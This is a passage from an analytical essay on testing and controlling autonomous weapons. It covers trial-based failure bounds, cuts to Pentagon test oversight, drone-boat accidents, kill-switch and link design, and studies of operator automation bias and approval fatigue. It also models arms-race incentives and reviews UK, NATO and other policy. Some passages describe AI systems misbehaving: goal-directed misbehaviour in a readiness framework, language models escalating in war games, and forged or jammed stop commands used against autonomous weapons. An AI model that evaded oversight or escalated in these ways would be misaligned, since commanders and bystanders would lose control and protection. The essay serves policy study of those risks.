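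This works only if somebody notices the wrong strikes, so monitoring after fielding is part of the test. Suppose investigators learn of only one in five, because the rest happen behind enemy lines or after the video cuts out. A clean record then supports a bound of about 15/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and the unit needs five times as many flights to reach the same bound.

### Making alignment a condition of readiness

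The Pentagon has long rated new equipment by Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real operations. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A target-recognition program could reach level 7 by working in a prototype in the field, then fail on something unlike its training data.

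They would add five criteria, and a system would have to meet a minimum standard in each before deployment. The first is alignment, which they define as how far a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs match the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders have set. The other four are justified confidence (test evidence that the system works and an understanding of how it fails), governance, data readiness and human readiness. Governance includes tracking software versions and monitoring performance for changes, because a model that was ready when it entered service may no longer be ready after retraining.

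Testers would judge alignment by running the system through scenarios designed to elicit forbidden actions, and the system would fail if it took one. A loitering munition, for example, would have to observe no-strike zones and ceasefires and not search for targets outside its authorisation. Because the definition of alignment covers objectives as well as behaviour, a reviewer who applied it properly would also have to ask how developers scored the system's behaviour during training. The Pentagon's directive does not require reviewers to ask this.

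Browne and Bailey acknowledge that complete assurance is arguably impossible and that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgement. They suggest a threshold such as no violation of certain constraints in extensive testing. The amount of testing would matter a great deal, because passing 300 scenarios without a violation rules out only a rate above 1 in 100, and only for scenarios like those in the test. They also wrote the framework for narrow AI under human supervision, so a weapon that searches for targets without supervision would need a stricter version. Even so, the proposal would make goal-directed misbehaviour a separate item on the checklist, and a programme could start using parts of the proposal now.

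### Fewer people to check the tests

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests themselves, and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983, partly because soldiers in Vietnam had fought with M16 rifles that jammed. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, so the office can report unfavourably on a weapon that a service is eager to buy.

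In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows how the cut affected different areas and how far they had recovered by January 2026.

| Area | Civilian posts, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
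|---|---|---|---|
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The posts in the first column add up to 89, not 126, so the size of the cut depends on which starting figure is right. Either way, the recovery was uneven. The cyber programme has nearly all its posts back, while the land-warfare staff is about a quarter of its former size. The office may therefore be better able to assess whether someone can hack a ground-launched drone than whether the drone attacks the right vehicle.

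The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and lacked specialists in electronic warfare. That gap matters for weapons meant to work under jamming. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), staff also had no access to the contractor-managed central store of test data for about two months.

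GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's work but also reduced its capacity. It concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times points out that the auditors did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

The office may be especially likely to overlook autonomous weapons because many come from fast-track programmes. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for fielding prototypes and new equipment quickly. Its staff warned that the services could use that route to avoid operational testing. The directive's test requirements still apply, but without the office's oversight a service would judge for itself whether its weapons had met them.

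### The Pentagon's reasons and Congress's response

Hegseth said the testing office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said of the wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is reasonable if the greatest danger to troops is not having a weapon at all. But a fault that testers would have found becomes an operational risk once the weapon reaches a unit, so cutting tests can increase both risks.

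Congress did not accept the saving at first. It provided $336.1 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2026, only slightly less than the $348.7 million of the year before. For fiscal 2027 the Department of War has asked for $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds, according to its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Over the same period it wants its total budget for research, development and testing to grow from $210 billion to $344 billion. The office's share of that total would fall from about one dollar in 630 to one in 3,060.

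The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. On 12 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth that GAO's findings showed he was not meeting that requirement. They asked him to reverse the cuts and hand over any analysis behind them. In August 2025 the Pentagon sent Warren an oversight list of 251 programmes, and two days later the office removed 94 of them from the list on its website and backdated the new list to July, according to Senator Warren's office (2025).

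Members of the House also want more places to test. The House defence bill, in a version published by the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, would set up test corridors for small drones and have officials work out how to reproduce jamming and the loss of satellite navigation there. Another proposal before the House Armed Services Committee would create regional test hubs. Realistic ranges would make tests more like combat, but independent staff would still be needed to judge the results.

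Outsiders now find it harder to follow those results. In late July 2026 the office took down its public annual reports, which went back 25 years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, as reported in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is plausible, since the reports describe real faults in weapons that troops still use. However, the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version whenever a report is restricted. The removal was also a poor way to keep secrets, because many of the reports still opened for anyone who had the direct link, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

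### The Navy's drone boats

Some failures show up in very few trials. In August 2025 Reuters reported that two of the US Navy's drone boats had collided in a test off California. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software problem, the other hit it, rode up over its deck and landed back in the water. In a test some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. He survived. Reuters attributed the mishaps to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

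A supporter of testing could say that the trials worked, because the Navy found these problems off its own coast and not in battle. They were not the rare failures that take 30,000 trials to find. They suggest that the boats were at an early stage, when each new test is likely to reveal a major problem. The communication problem shows why the complete boat needs testing, since a hull and an autonomy program that each pass their own tests may still fail together.

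The House bill would give the Navy 180 days to ensure that its drone boats can operate autonomously when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable. The Navy would also have to brief Congress on whether the boats can stay within their safety limits and end a mission in those conditions. 180 days is enough time to fix a boat that often stalls. Running 20 trials a day over that period would give about 3,600 trials. If none failed and the software didn't change, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 1,200.

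### Does combat in Ukraine test weapons faster?

Supporters of rapid fielding reasonably reply that Ukraine's armed forces fly more drones in five days than a test range could in four years. The drones fly through real smoke and jamming, against an adapting enemy whose effort and motivation no adversarial test team can match. If Russian troops find a decoy that works, Ukrainian hit rates fall and developers hear about it within weeks.

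Combat is very good at revealing frequent faults that the crew can see, such as trackers that lose a moving vehicle, batteries that fail in the cold, and guidance that a common jammer defeats. These may be most of the faults that matter for terminal guidance, in which a pilot has already chosen the target.

Combat is much worse at revealing strikes on the wrong target. The drone destroys itself, jamming has often cut the video, and the place it hit may be in enemy hands. Crews also have more reason to report a hit than a mistake. Combat will not reveal an intrusion that Russia is saving for a major offensive, or show whether a drone obeys a recall if nobody sends one. And a drone that works over Ukrainian fields has not been tested in the conditions of another war. Patriot crews learned how their system behaved among thousands of friendly aircraft only when they had to operate it in those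 conditions.

The flights are also weaker evidence than the total implies, because they do not all test the same drone. If Ukraine's 200,000 flights a month were spread evenly over 100 types, each with new software every month, each version would fly 2,000 times. If every strike were checked and none had hit a wrong target, that would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 670. If only one in five wrong strikes were detected, finding none would rule out only a rate above about 1 in 130.

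An army could learn more from the same war by properly checking a random sample of strikes. A second drone could film one attack in ten, and officers who did not order the attack could review the footage to see what was hit. For a type of drone that flew 20,000 times a month with unchanged software, this would produce 2,000 checked strikes a month and reach 30,000 in 15 months.

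## Can human supervision keep a failure small?

Tests cannot rule out every rare failure, so planners also try to limit how much harm a failure does. They usually rely on a person to stop the weapon, which works only if that person notices the failure in time and can still reach the weapon.

### Approving, watching or only launching

A person can approve each attack, watch the weapon and stop it when necessary, or launch it with no means of intervening afterwards.

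A weapon that needs approval finds a target, sends an operator a picture and holds its fire until the operator answers. Scharre thought a link with fairly low capacity would be enough for this. If the link fails, the weapon does not attack. The main drawback is the time operators need. Suppose each of 50 drones finds a target every 10 seconds, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check a picture. The drones would send 300 requests a minute and each operator could answer three, so the unit would need 100 operators.

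Supervising the weapon takes fewer people because it attacks unless somebody objects. But the operator has to stay attentive through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and then react faster than the weapon does harm. The link to the weapon also has to be working when the failure happens. Scharre compares this to letting an inattentive passenger grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control".

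A weapon that nobody can reach after launch needs no link or attention in flight, so the operator has to make every judgement before launching it. He cannot check whether a particular gun stands too close to houses, because the weapon has not found the gun yet. He can only decide whether attacking guns anywhere in the area the weapon will search is acceptable.

A weapon may hit the wrong target even when an operator approves the attack or monitors the weapon, and the operator may learn of the failure only from the result. The operator then helps mainly by preventing the next wrong attack.

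### Rate multiplied by delay

Planners can estimate Scharre's damage potential, the harm done before a person steps in, with a simple calculation. Let *n* be the number of weapons with the same fault and *r* the rate at which each one attacks. The number of attacks before they stop is:

*n* × *r* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit the order)

Suppose a weapon attacks once every 10 seconds. Its operator takes 60 seconds to notice that it is hitting lorries and 30 seconds to decide to stop it, and the order takes 10 seconds to arrive. In those 100 seconds the weapon makes 10 attacks. If 50 weapons have the same fault and one order stops them all, they make 500 attacks. An instant radio link would prevent only 50 of those, but halving the time the operator takes to notice would prevent 150.

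Operators can take much longer than a minute to notice a failure. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, in which several automatic safety systems acted within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, partly because a repair tag covered its indicator light. They took two hours and 20 minutes to find another valve that had stuck open. If each weapon attacked once every 10 seconds, it could make 48 attacks in eight minutes. A burning lorry is easier to recognise than a stuck valve if someone can see it.

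Requiring human approval reduces the number of wrong attacks because each weapon has to wait for an operator after every attack. If 50 operators each approve one wrong target and then see what it was, there are 50 wrong attacks instead of 500.

### Limits that work without a link

When the enemy jams the link, a stop order cannot arrive until the jamming ends. Meanwhile, the weapons can keep attacking until they run out of ammunition, reach their time limit for attacks or find nothing more to attack in their search area, whichever happens first.

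| Limit | Most attacks by one drone | Most attacks by 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stops it after 100 seconds | 10 | 500 |
| Four bombs | 4 | 200 |
| Timer that allows 30 seconds of attacks | 3 | 150 |
| Separate search areas, each with two possible targets | 2 | 100 |
| One warhead, which destroys the drone | 1 | 50 |

A drone that carries four bombs cannot drop more, however its software is altered. Limits on time and area are easier to defeat. An intruder who has altered the software may be able to disable the timer, and false navigation signals can shift the search area without any intrusion.

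A commander with 50 single-use drones can also limit the damage by launching them in waves. If he sends 10 and checks what they hit before sending the next 10, a fault that makes every drone attack the wrong thing causes 10 wrong strikes instead of 50. He needs a scout or another drone to see the results, and the pause gives the enemy time to recover. Launching in waves would be a poor way to defend a base against a mass attack.

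### The stop command is also a way in

The Patriot crews could switch off their launchers by hand, but a drone 20 kilometres away needs a radio command. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a software "kill switch" works only while the link is up and the weapon still responds to commands. An enemy can jam the link to keep a failure going, and one who can forge the stop command can end an attack. But if designers remove the command, nobody can recall the weapon when friendly infantry enter its search area.

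A channel that accepts more than a stop command is even more dangerous. Someone who hijacks a remotely piloted aircraft has to reproduce its controls to fly it. According to Defense One, someone who hijacks an autonomous one only has to change its higher-level orders, and the aircraft will carry them out. Designers can reduce this danger by making the drone accept an authenticated order to stop but no order to attack. An intruder could then use that channel to ground the drones but not to redirect them. Each drone could also have its own key, so that an enemy who extracted the key from a captured drone could not use it to stop the others.

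Designers also have to choose what the weapon does when it hears nothing.

| Design | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy forges a message | Can the commander end the attack early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack until told to stop | The attack continues until ammunition or fuel runs out | The attack ends | Only while the link works |
| Stop unless someone renews permission | The attack ends | The attack may continue after the commander withdraws permission | Yes, by sending nothing |
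| Stop after a set time | No effect | There is no message to forge | No |
| Stop on command or after a set time | The attack continues until the time runs out | The attack ends | Only while the link works |

Requiring renewed permission gives bystanders the most protection under jamming. If the drone needs a new signal every 30 seconds, it can make at most three more attacks after it loses the link. But the enemy can then stop the drone with a jammer, which removes much of the advantage of autonomy.

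For a drone that has to work under jamming, a stop command combined with a timer seems the better compromise. The timer ends the mission by default, and the commander can end it sooner if he can reach the drone. A timer alone is not enough, since ten minutes would allow 60 attacks at the rate above, so the drone should also carry little ammunition. Designers must make sure that stopping is safe, because a drone that stops over a town still has an explosive on board.

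A defensive gun on a crewed ship needs to keep operating by default when it loses contact with a distant headquarters. Stopping would leave the ship exposed, and sailors on board can still cut the gun's power.

A weapon that does not respond to its stop command can cause trouble without attacking anyone. Scharre likens it to a "mad guard dog". Friendly troops would have to avoid the area, as they would a minefield, until they knew the weapon had shut down.

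### Do operators catch mistakes?

Requiring human approval prevents a wrong strike only if the operator rejects bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is a tendency to reject such advice even when it is good.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people deferred very strongly to a robot's advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures flash past, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot then gave a random answer, and participants could change their own before deciding whether to fire a missile. In an experiment with 135 participants, people changed their answer in 58 per cent of disagreements with the robot, and their accuracy in those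 cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In another with 423 participants, they changed it in 67 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

These were not military samples, and the researchers designed the task to make people unsure of what they had seen. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a task that was easier to check to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

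In the easier rounds, where the aircraft's features were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Using a model, the researchers estimated that these rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when the advice was wrong. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they had also done much better in the practice rounds, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

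Members of the public in this experiment deferred to the advice less often than Holbrook's participants did, even allowing for the studies' different ways of counting. The most likely reason is that they could check the advice against the picture. Human approval is therefore probably a much better safeguard when the drone sends a clear image than when it sends a blurred one labelled "gun".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because they counted people who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. Judging by the number of trials, these seem to have included people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

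Soldiers may sometimes trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting system. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the advice came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many bystanders might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference.

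Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study. The comparison also measures willingness to approve rather than the ability to tell good advice from bad. But its result fits a pattern in civilian research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully.

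Good test results may make operators less careful. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they heard that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that testing was still under way. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible on average, but it would make operators less likely to catch a fault that the tests had missed. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

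### Watching for something that rarely happens

The West Point experiment did not test whether people notice a failure without being prompted to look, which is the main task of someone watching an autonomous weapon. Research on that problem began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts his finding that people watching a simulated radar display for rare signals became markedly worse at detecting them within the first half hour.

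A recent experiment suggests that much shorter waits also slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People reacted more slowly after the longer gaps. They gave no answer in about 10 per cent of trials.

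Twelve people are too few for a reliable estimate of the delay, and none of them had a ship to protect. The longest wait for a fault was also only a minute and a half, whereas the crew of a defensive gun may watch for weeks without seeing one. Planners should therefore be wary of basing the damage calculation on reaction times from a short exercise.

### People also choose the wrong target

A human check can add a mistake, but removing the check would not necessarily leave fewer mistakes. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that identification. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted software that was wrong. Participants in Holbrook's experiments misidentified 28 to 35 per cent of targets even without advice.

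Suppose a drone proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. An operator who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong targets and 10 per cent of the correct ones prevents 16 unintended engagements but gives up 98 attacks on correct targets. The check is worth having if one unintended engagement does more than about six times the harm that one successful attack prevents.

Human checks are more useful against a fault that keeps recurring. Suppose a careless operator has a one-in-ten chance of recognising each wrong target, but grounds the fleet as soon as he recognises one. On average he approves nine wrong attacks first, which is bad but much better than letting 50 drones use up 200 bombs. This assumes that each picture gives him a fresh chance to notice the error. If an enemy has disguised lorries so well that they look like guns to people too, the operator may approve every attack.

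### When approval becomes a formality

An operator cannot check much if requests arrive too quickly. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. An officer who spent an hour on each target would need 50 hours to review one day's targets from the AI system. He is more concerned that forces will attack far more lawful targets simply because they can find them, so faster target production could increase destruction even if every approval were correct.

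Israel's Lavender system, which generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza, is the best-known example of the dispute over approval. The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion site, recounts reports that personnel approved some of its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military said the system was a database that helps human analysts and called the reported figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of such quick approval were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, asking operators to take longer would not address the main problem.

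Developers of civilian AI agents have found a similar weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both identified "approval fatigue", in which users get used to confirmation prompts and begin approving them without looking. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately. An enemy could try the same against a drone unit by setting out hundreds of cheap decoys, so that the operators are tired or hurried when a picture of a lorry arrives.

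Software can also narrow the options before anyone sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a "triage trap" and blames institutions that reward speed over deliberation. A commander who sees three guns proposed as targets can reject any of them, but he will not know about a fourth that the software left out because it was harder to classify.

The Cove describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's AI has recommended. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The article's proposals include a second approver for high-risk strikes and a short script in which the lawyer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The lawyer's question is valuable because a second officer given the same faulty information may make the same mistake.

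Official policy does not specify how many weapons one person may supervise or how long an approval should take. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A unit could set its own limits on both the number of weapons and the approval time, and test them during exercises by slipping known wrong targets into the operators' queue.

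### When two automated forces meet

A single mistake could spread further if it sets off the other side's weapons. Suppose each side's weapons answer every shot with two, and each reply takes 10 seconds. One mistaken shot leads to volleys of 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 70 seconds the two sides have fired 255 shots, and a commander who needs 100 seconds to stop his weapons has not yet stopped them. If each shot drew only one in reply, the total would be eight. A planner can therefore slow such an exchange in advance by limiting how many shots a weapon may fire in reply.

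Defense One calls the extreme case a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices plunge, and Defense One suggests human circuit breakers for weapons. But a stock exchange can halt every trader at once, whereas a commander who halts his own weapons may leave the enemy's still firing. Opposing forces would need to agree, before a crisis began, on a way to stop together.

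Such an exchange could happen without a malfunction and without software that tends to escalate, as some language models appeared to in war games. Scharre points out that a reusable armed drone can patrol during a crisis, whereas launching a single-use Harpy amounts to a decision to attack. If the patrolling drone destroys an enemy radar before its own government has decided to fight, it may start a war even though the radar was a valid target.

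Brookings (2020) questions the common claim that replacing personnel with AI will speed up combat and make accidental escalation more likely. It argues that AI makes prediction easier, but that people still have to judge which outcomes they want, and that wars fought with AI may drag on inconclusively. This argument seems plausible for a campaign in which commanders decide each day whether to attack, but it is less reassuring when two groups of weapons are already within range of each other and have permission to return fire.

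## Does military competition lead planners to discount the risks?

A country can reduce the risks of its autonomous weapons by testing them for longer, buying fewer of them and assigning more people to watch them. But its rival may do none of this, and planners worry about falling behind. Whether that worry justifies taking more risk depends largely on whom an unreliable weapon harms.

### Two countries with the same drone

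Suppose two rival countries have each developed the drone that searches a wood for guns. Each can field it now or spend another year testing it, and neither can see how much the other tests. If only one country fields the drone now, that country gains an advantage worth 4 points and its rival loses 4. If both field it now, the advantages cancel out.

An untested drone also causes accidents. The country that fields it loses 2 points in these accidents, for dead soldiers and lost equipment. Its rival loses 1 point, for instance because a stray drone starts a fight that neither government wanted. The third column of the table shows one country's results under these assumptions, and the last two columns show its results under different ones.

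| This country | Its rival | Own accidents cost 2 | Own accidents cost 5 | Own accidents cost 3, and being first gains only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fields now | Tests | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Tests | Fields now | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Fields now | Fields now | −3 | −6 | −4 |

When accidents reduce a country's payoff by 2, each country does better by fielding now, whatever its rival does. Fielding now is worth 2 instead of 0 if the rival tests, and −3 instead of −5 if the rival also fields now. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries field the drone and end up with −3, although each would have had 0 if both had tested.

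When the harm from accidents is set at 5, testing is better whatever the rival does. If a country gains as much by being first as it loses by being second, fielding early is worthwhile only if the advantage is greater than the harm the drone does to its own side. Harm to the rival doesn't affect the decision, because the country that causes it doesn't suffer it.

A selfish planner still has good reason to be cautious about a weapon that may hurt its user. Patriot killed three friendly airmen in a campaign in which it intercepted every missile that threatened the areas it was defending. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a US Navy drone boat had been out of human control for only three minutes when it capsized a support vessel. A selfish planner has much less reason to worry that a weapon may hit a farmer's lorry in enemy territory. He might thoroughly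 test whether a drone recognises friendly tanks but barely test whether it can tell lorries from guns.

A planner may also underestimate the harm to their own side. An intrusion that an enemy is saving for the first day of a war does no damage until then, and a rare fault may not show up in trials. A government could therefore rush because it expects accidents to do 2 units of harm when they will do 5.

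Being first is also worth less if the rival catches up quickly. Suppose each month of lead is worth 1 point, so 4 points equal a four-month lead. If the rival can copy the drone in six weeks, being first gains only 1.5 points, which is less than the 2 points lost to accidents. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI are short, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He was writing about AI regulation in general, and a lead in weapons could last longer if it depends on factories or trained crews. But his point seems strong for cheap drones that get new software every few months.

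In the last column, falling behind does more harm than getting ahead does good, as might be true for a country that wants only to defend itself. Its best choice is to do whatever its rival does, whether that is testing or fielding now. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is fielding now. Testing is worth −5*p* on average and fielding now is worth −1 − 3*p*, so the country should field now if *p* is more than one half. Two governments that would both prefer to test may still field now because each suspects the other of doing so.

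### How Britain assigns the risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, contains Britain's main rules for nearly all military AI, from personnel software to weapons. A team developing the search drone would estimate the likelihood and impact of possible harm and give the drone a risk rating. The part of the ministry responsible for the drone can approve it if the rating is minor or moderate. A major rating requires oversight by a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

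JSP 936 recommends that teams base the level of approval on the residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended". This could make a drone look safer than it is. A timer and a search box might reduce its risk rating from major to moderate, but an intruder who altered its software could disable both. JSP 936 separately requires teams to analyse failures and security threats, including threats to suppliers and data, and to report any remaining weaknesses to the person who owns the risk. A careful team would therefore notice the problem, but the drone could still be approved at the lower level.

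The British rules go somewhat further than the American directive on goal-directed misbehaviour. They cover reinforcement learning in autonomous systems and call on developers to justify and document the performance measures they use to optimise a design. A reviewer who read that record could see that the drone earned no points for breaking off. But this is recommended practice (a "should" in JSP 936), not a compulsory requirement (a "must").

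Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that risks are identified and managed when military needs conflict with ethical ones. All had nominated one by the time of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). The organisations' executive boards must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

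The ministry's cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools it relies on are still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement are expected to understand the risk and plan how to comply later. This is sensible in a new field, but it also allows a hurried programme to deploy a weapon before meeting every requirement. JSP 936 also sets no general maximum failure rate. It requires enough confidence to match "the risk associated with failure", so the risk owner decides how many trials are enough.

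### British ministers and their adversaries

British ministers have increasingly mentioned rivals when discussing autonomous weapons. In June 2023 James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, told Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", according to Anews' *UK minister* (2023). According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, the government told a House of Lords committee in March 2024 that adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible" with military AI, but also said that it shared the committee's caution.

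A month later the Earl of Minto, another defence minister, rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement on autonomous weapons as "a gift to our adversaries". He argued that countries that ignore international law could use a definition of these weapons to constrain countries that obey the law (Computer Weekly, *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*, 2024).

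In late May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove that person when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The newspaper's *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* also reports that some officials want human involvement to be optional.

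It is less clear whether policy has changed. Carns said that his view did not conflict with official policy, according to a Greek summary of the interview, in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). He may be right, since the policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement, which could mean setting a search area before launch. *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports that the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February because it thought them out of date, but this is weak evidence for an important claim. After the UN talks in November, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which select and engage targets must still involve people, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

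JSP 936 should be reviewed at least every two years, so a new version is due around the end of 2026. The War on the Rocks commentary *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and urges the government to make testing mandatory. JSP 936 already makes some tests mandatory, so it would help to know how often programmes get permission to depart from it.

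### What is known about other forces

NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for the responsible use of military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Governability is the most relevant here because it calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each country decides what the principles require. Some members besides Britain are debating whether to relax their limits, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

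A NATO board is also developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which Britain supports. If Britain could rely on tests that Poland had already done, for example, both could field a drone sooner without testing it less. This would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious among allies, though they would learn nothing about Russia from it.

Ukraine has the strongest reason to accept risk because more of its soldiers die with every month of delay. Little is public about what its defence ministry requires before a drone goes into combat. The ministry reported hits from the September trial of guided drones but not strikes on the wrong targets, and hits are much better evidence that a drone is useful than that it is safe. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise and attack preset types of military target, and TecnoAndroid reports that the drone needs no human confirmation.

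Such risks can also affect Ukraine's allies. In May a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. TecnoAndroid suggests Russian jamming of autonomous systems as one possible explanation, but nobody appears to have confirmed this publicly. Whatever the cause, a strike on Latvia also harms Ukraine, which depends on allies like Latvia.

Chinese military authors have discussed the danger that an enemy could deceive AI or that the AI could behave unpredictably. Foreign readers know this work mostly through translations and selected summaries, and journal articles don't show what Chinese testers do. China's 2018 position paper for the UN talks is more official. It says the weapons of concern have at least five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn in ways "exceeding human expectations".

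China recognises unpredictability as a danger but defines it narrowly. A search drone with a ten-minute timer and fixed software falls outside that definition, so China could build one and still support a ban on the weapons it described. The paper did not say how much testing such a drone would need.

Outsiders learn about Russia's autonomous weapons mainly from wreckage, Ukrainian intelligence and Russian diplomacy. Russia reportedly uses Lancet drones that can find targets by themselves, but in.gr notes that it is unclear how much people are involved in the final decision. Accounts of the July strike in Zaporizhzhia also conflict. War on the Rocks describes the drone as fully autonomous, but the New York Times investigation found that operators had directed it to the petrol station. A Western planner who accepted the first description might conclude that Russia had already abandoned human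 control and that the West had to catch up. Such a misjudgement can be enough to start a race when each side's best choice depends on the other's.

### Is competition the reason or the excuse?

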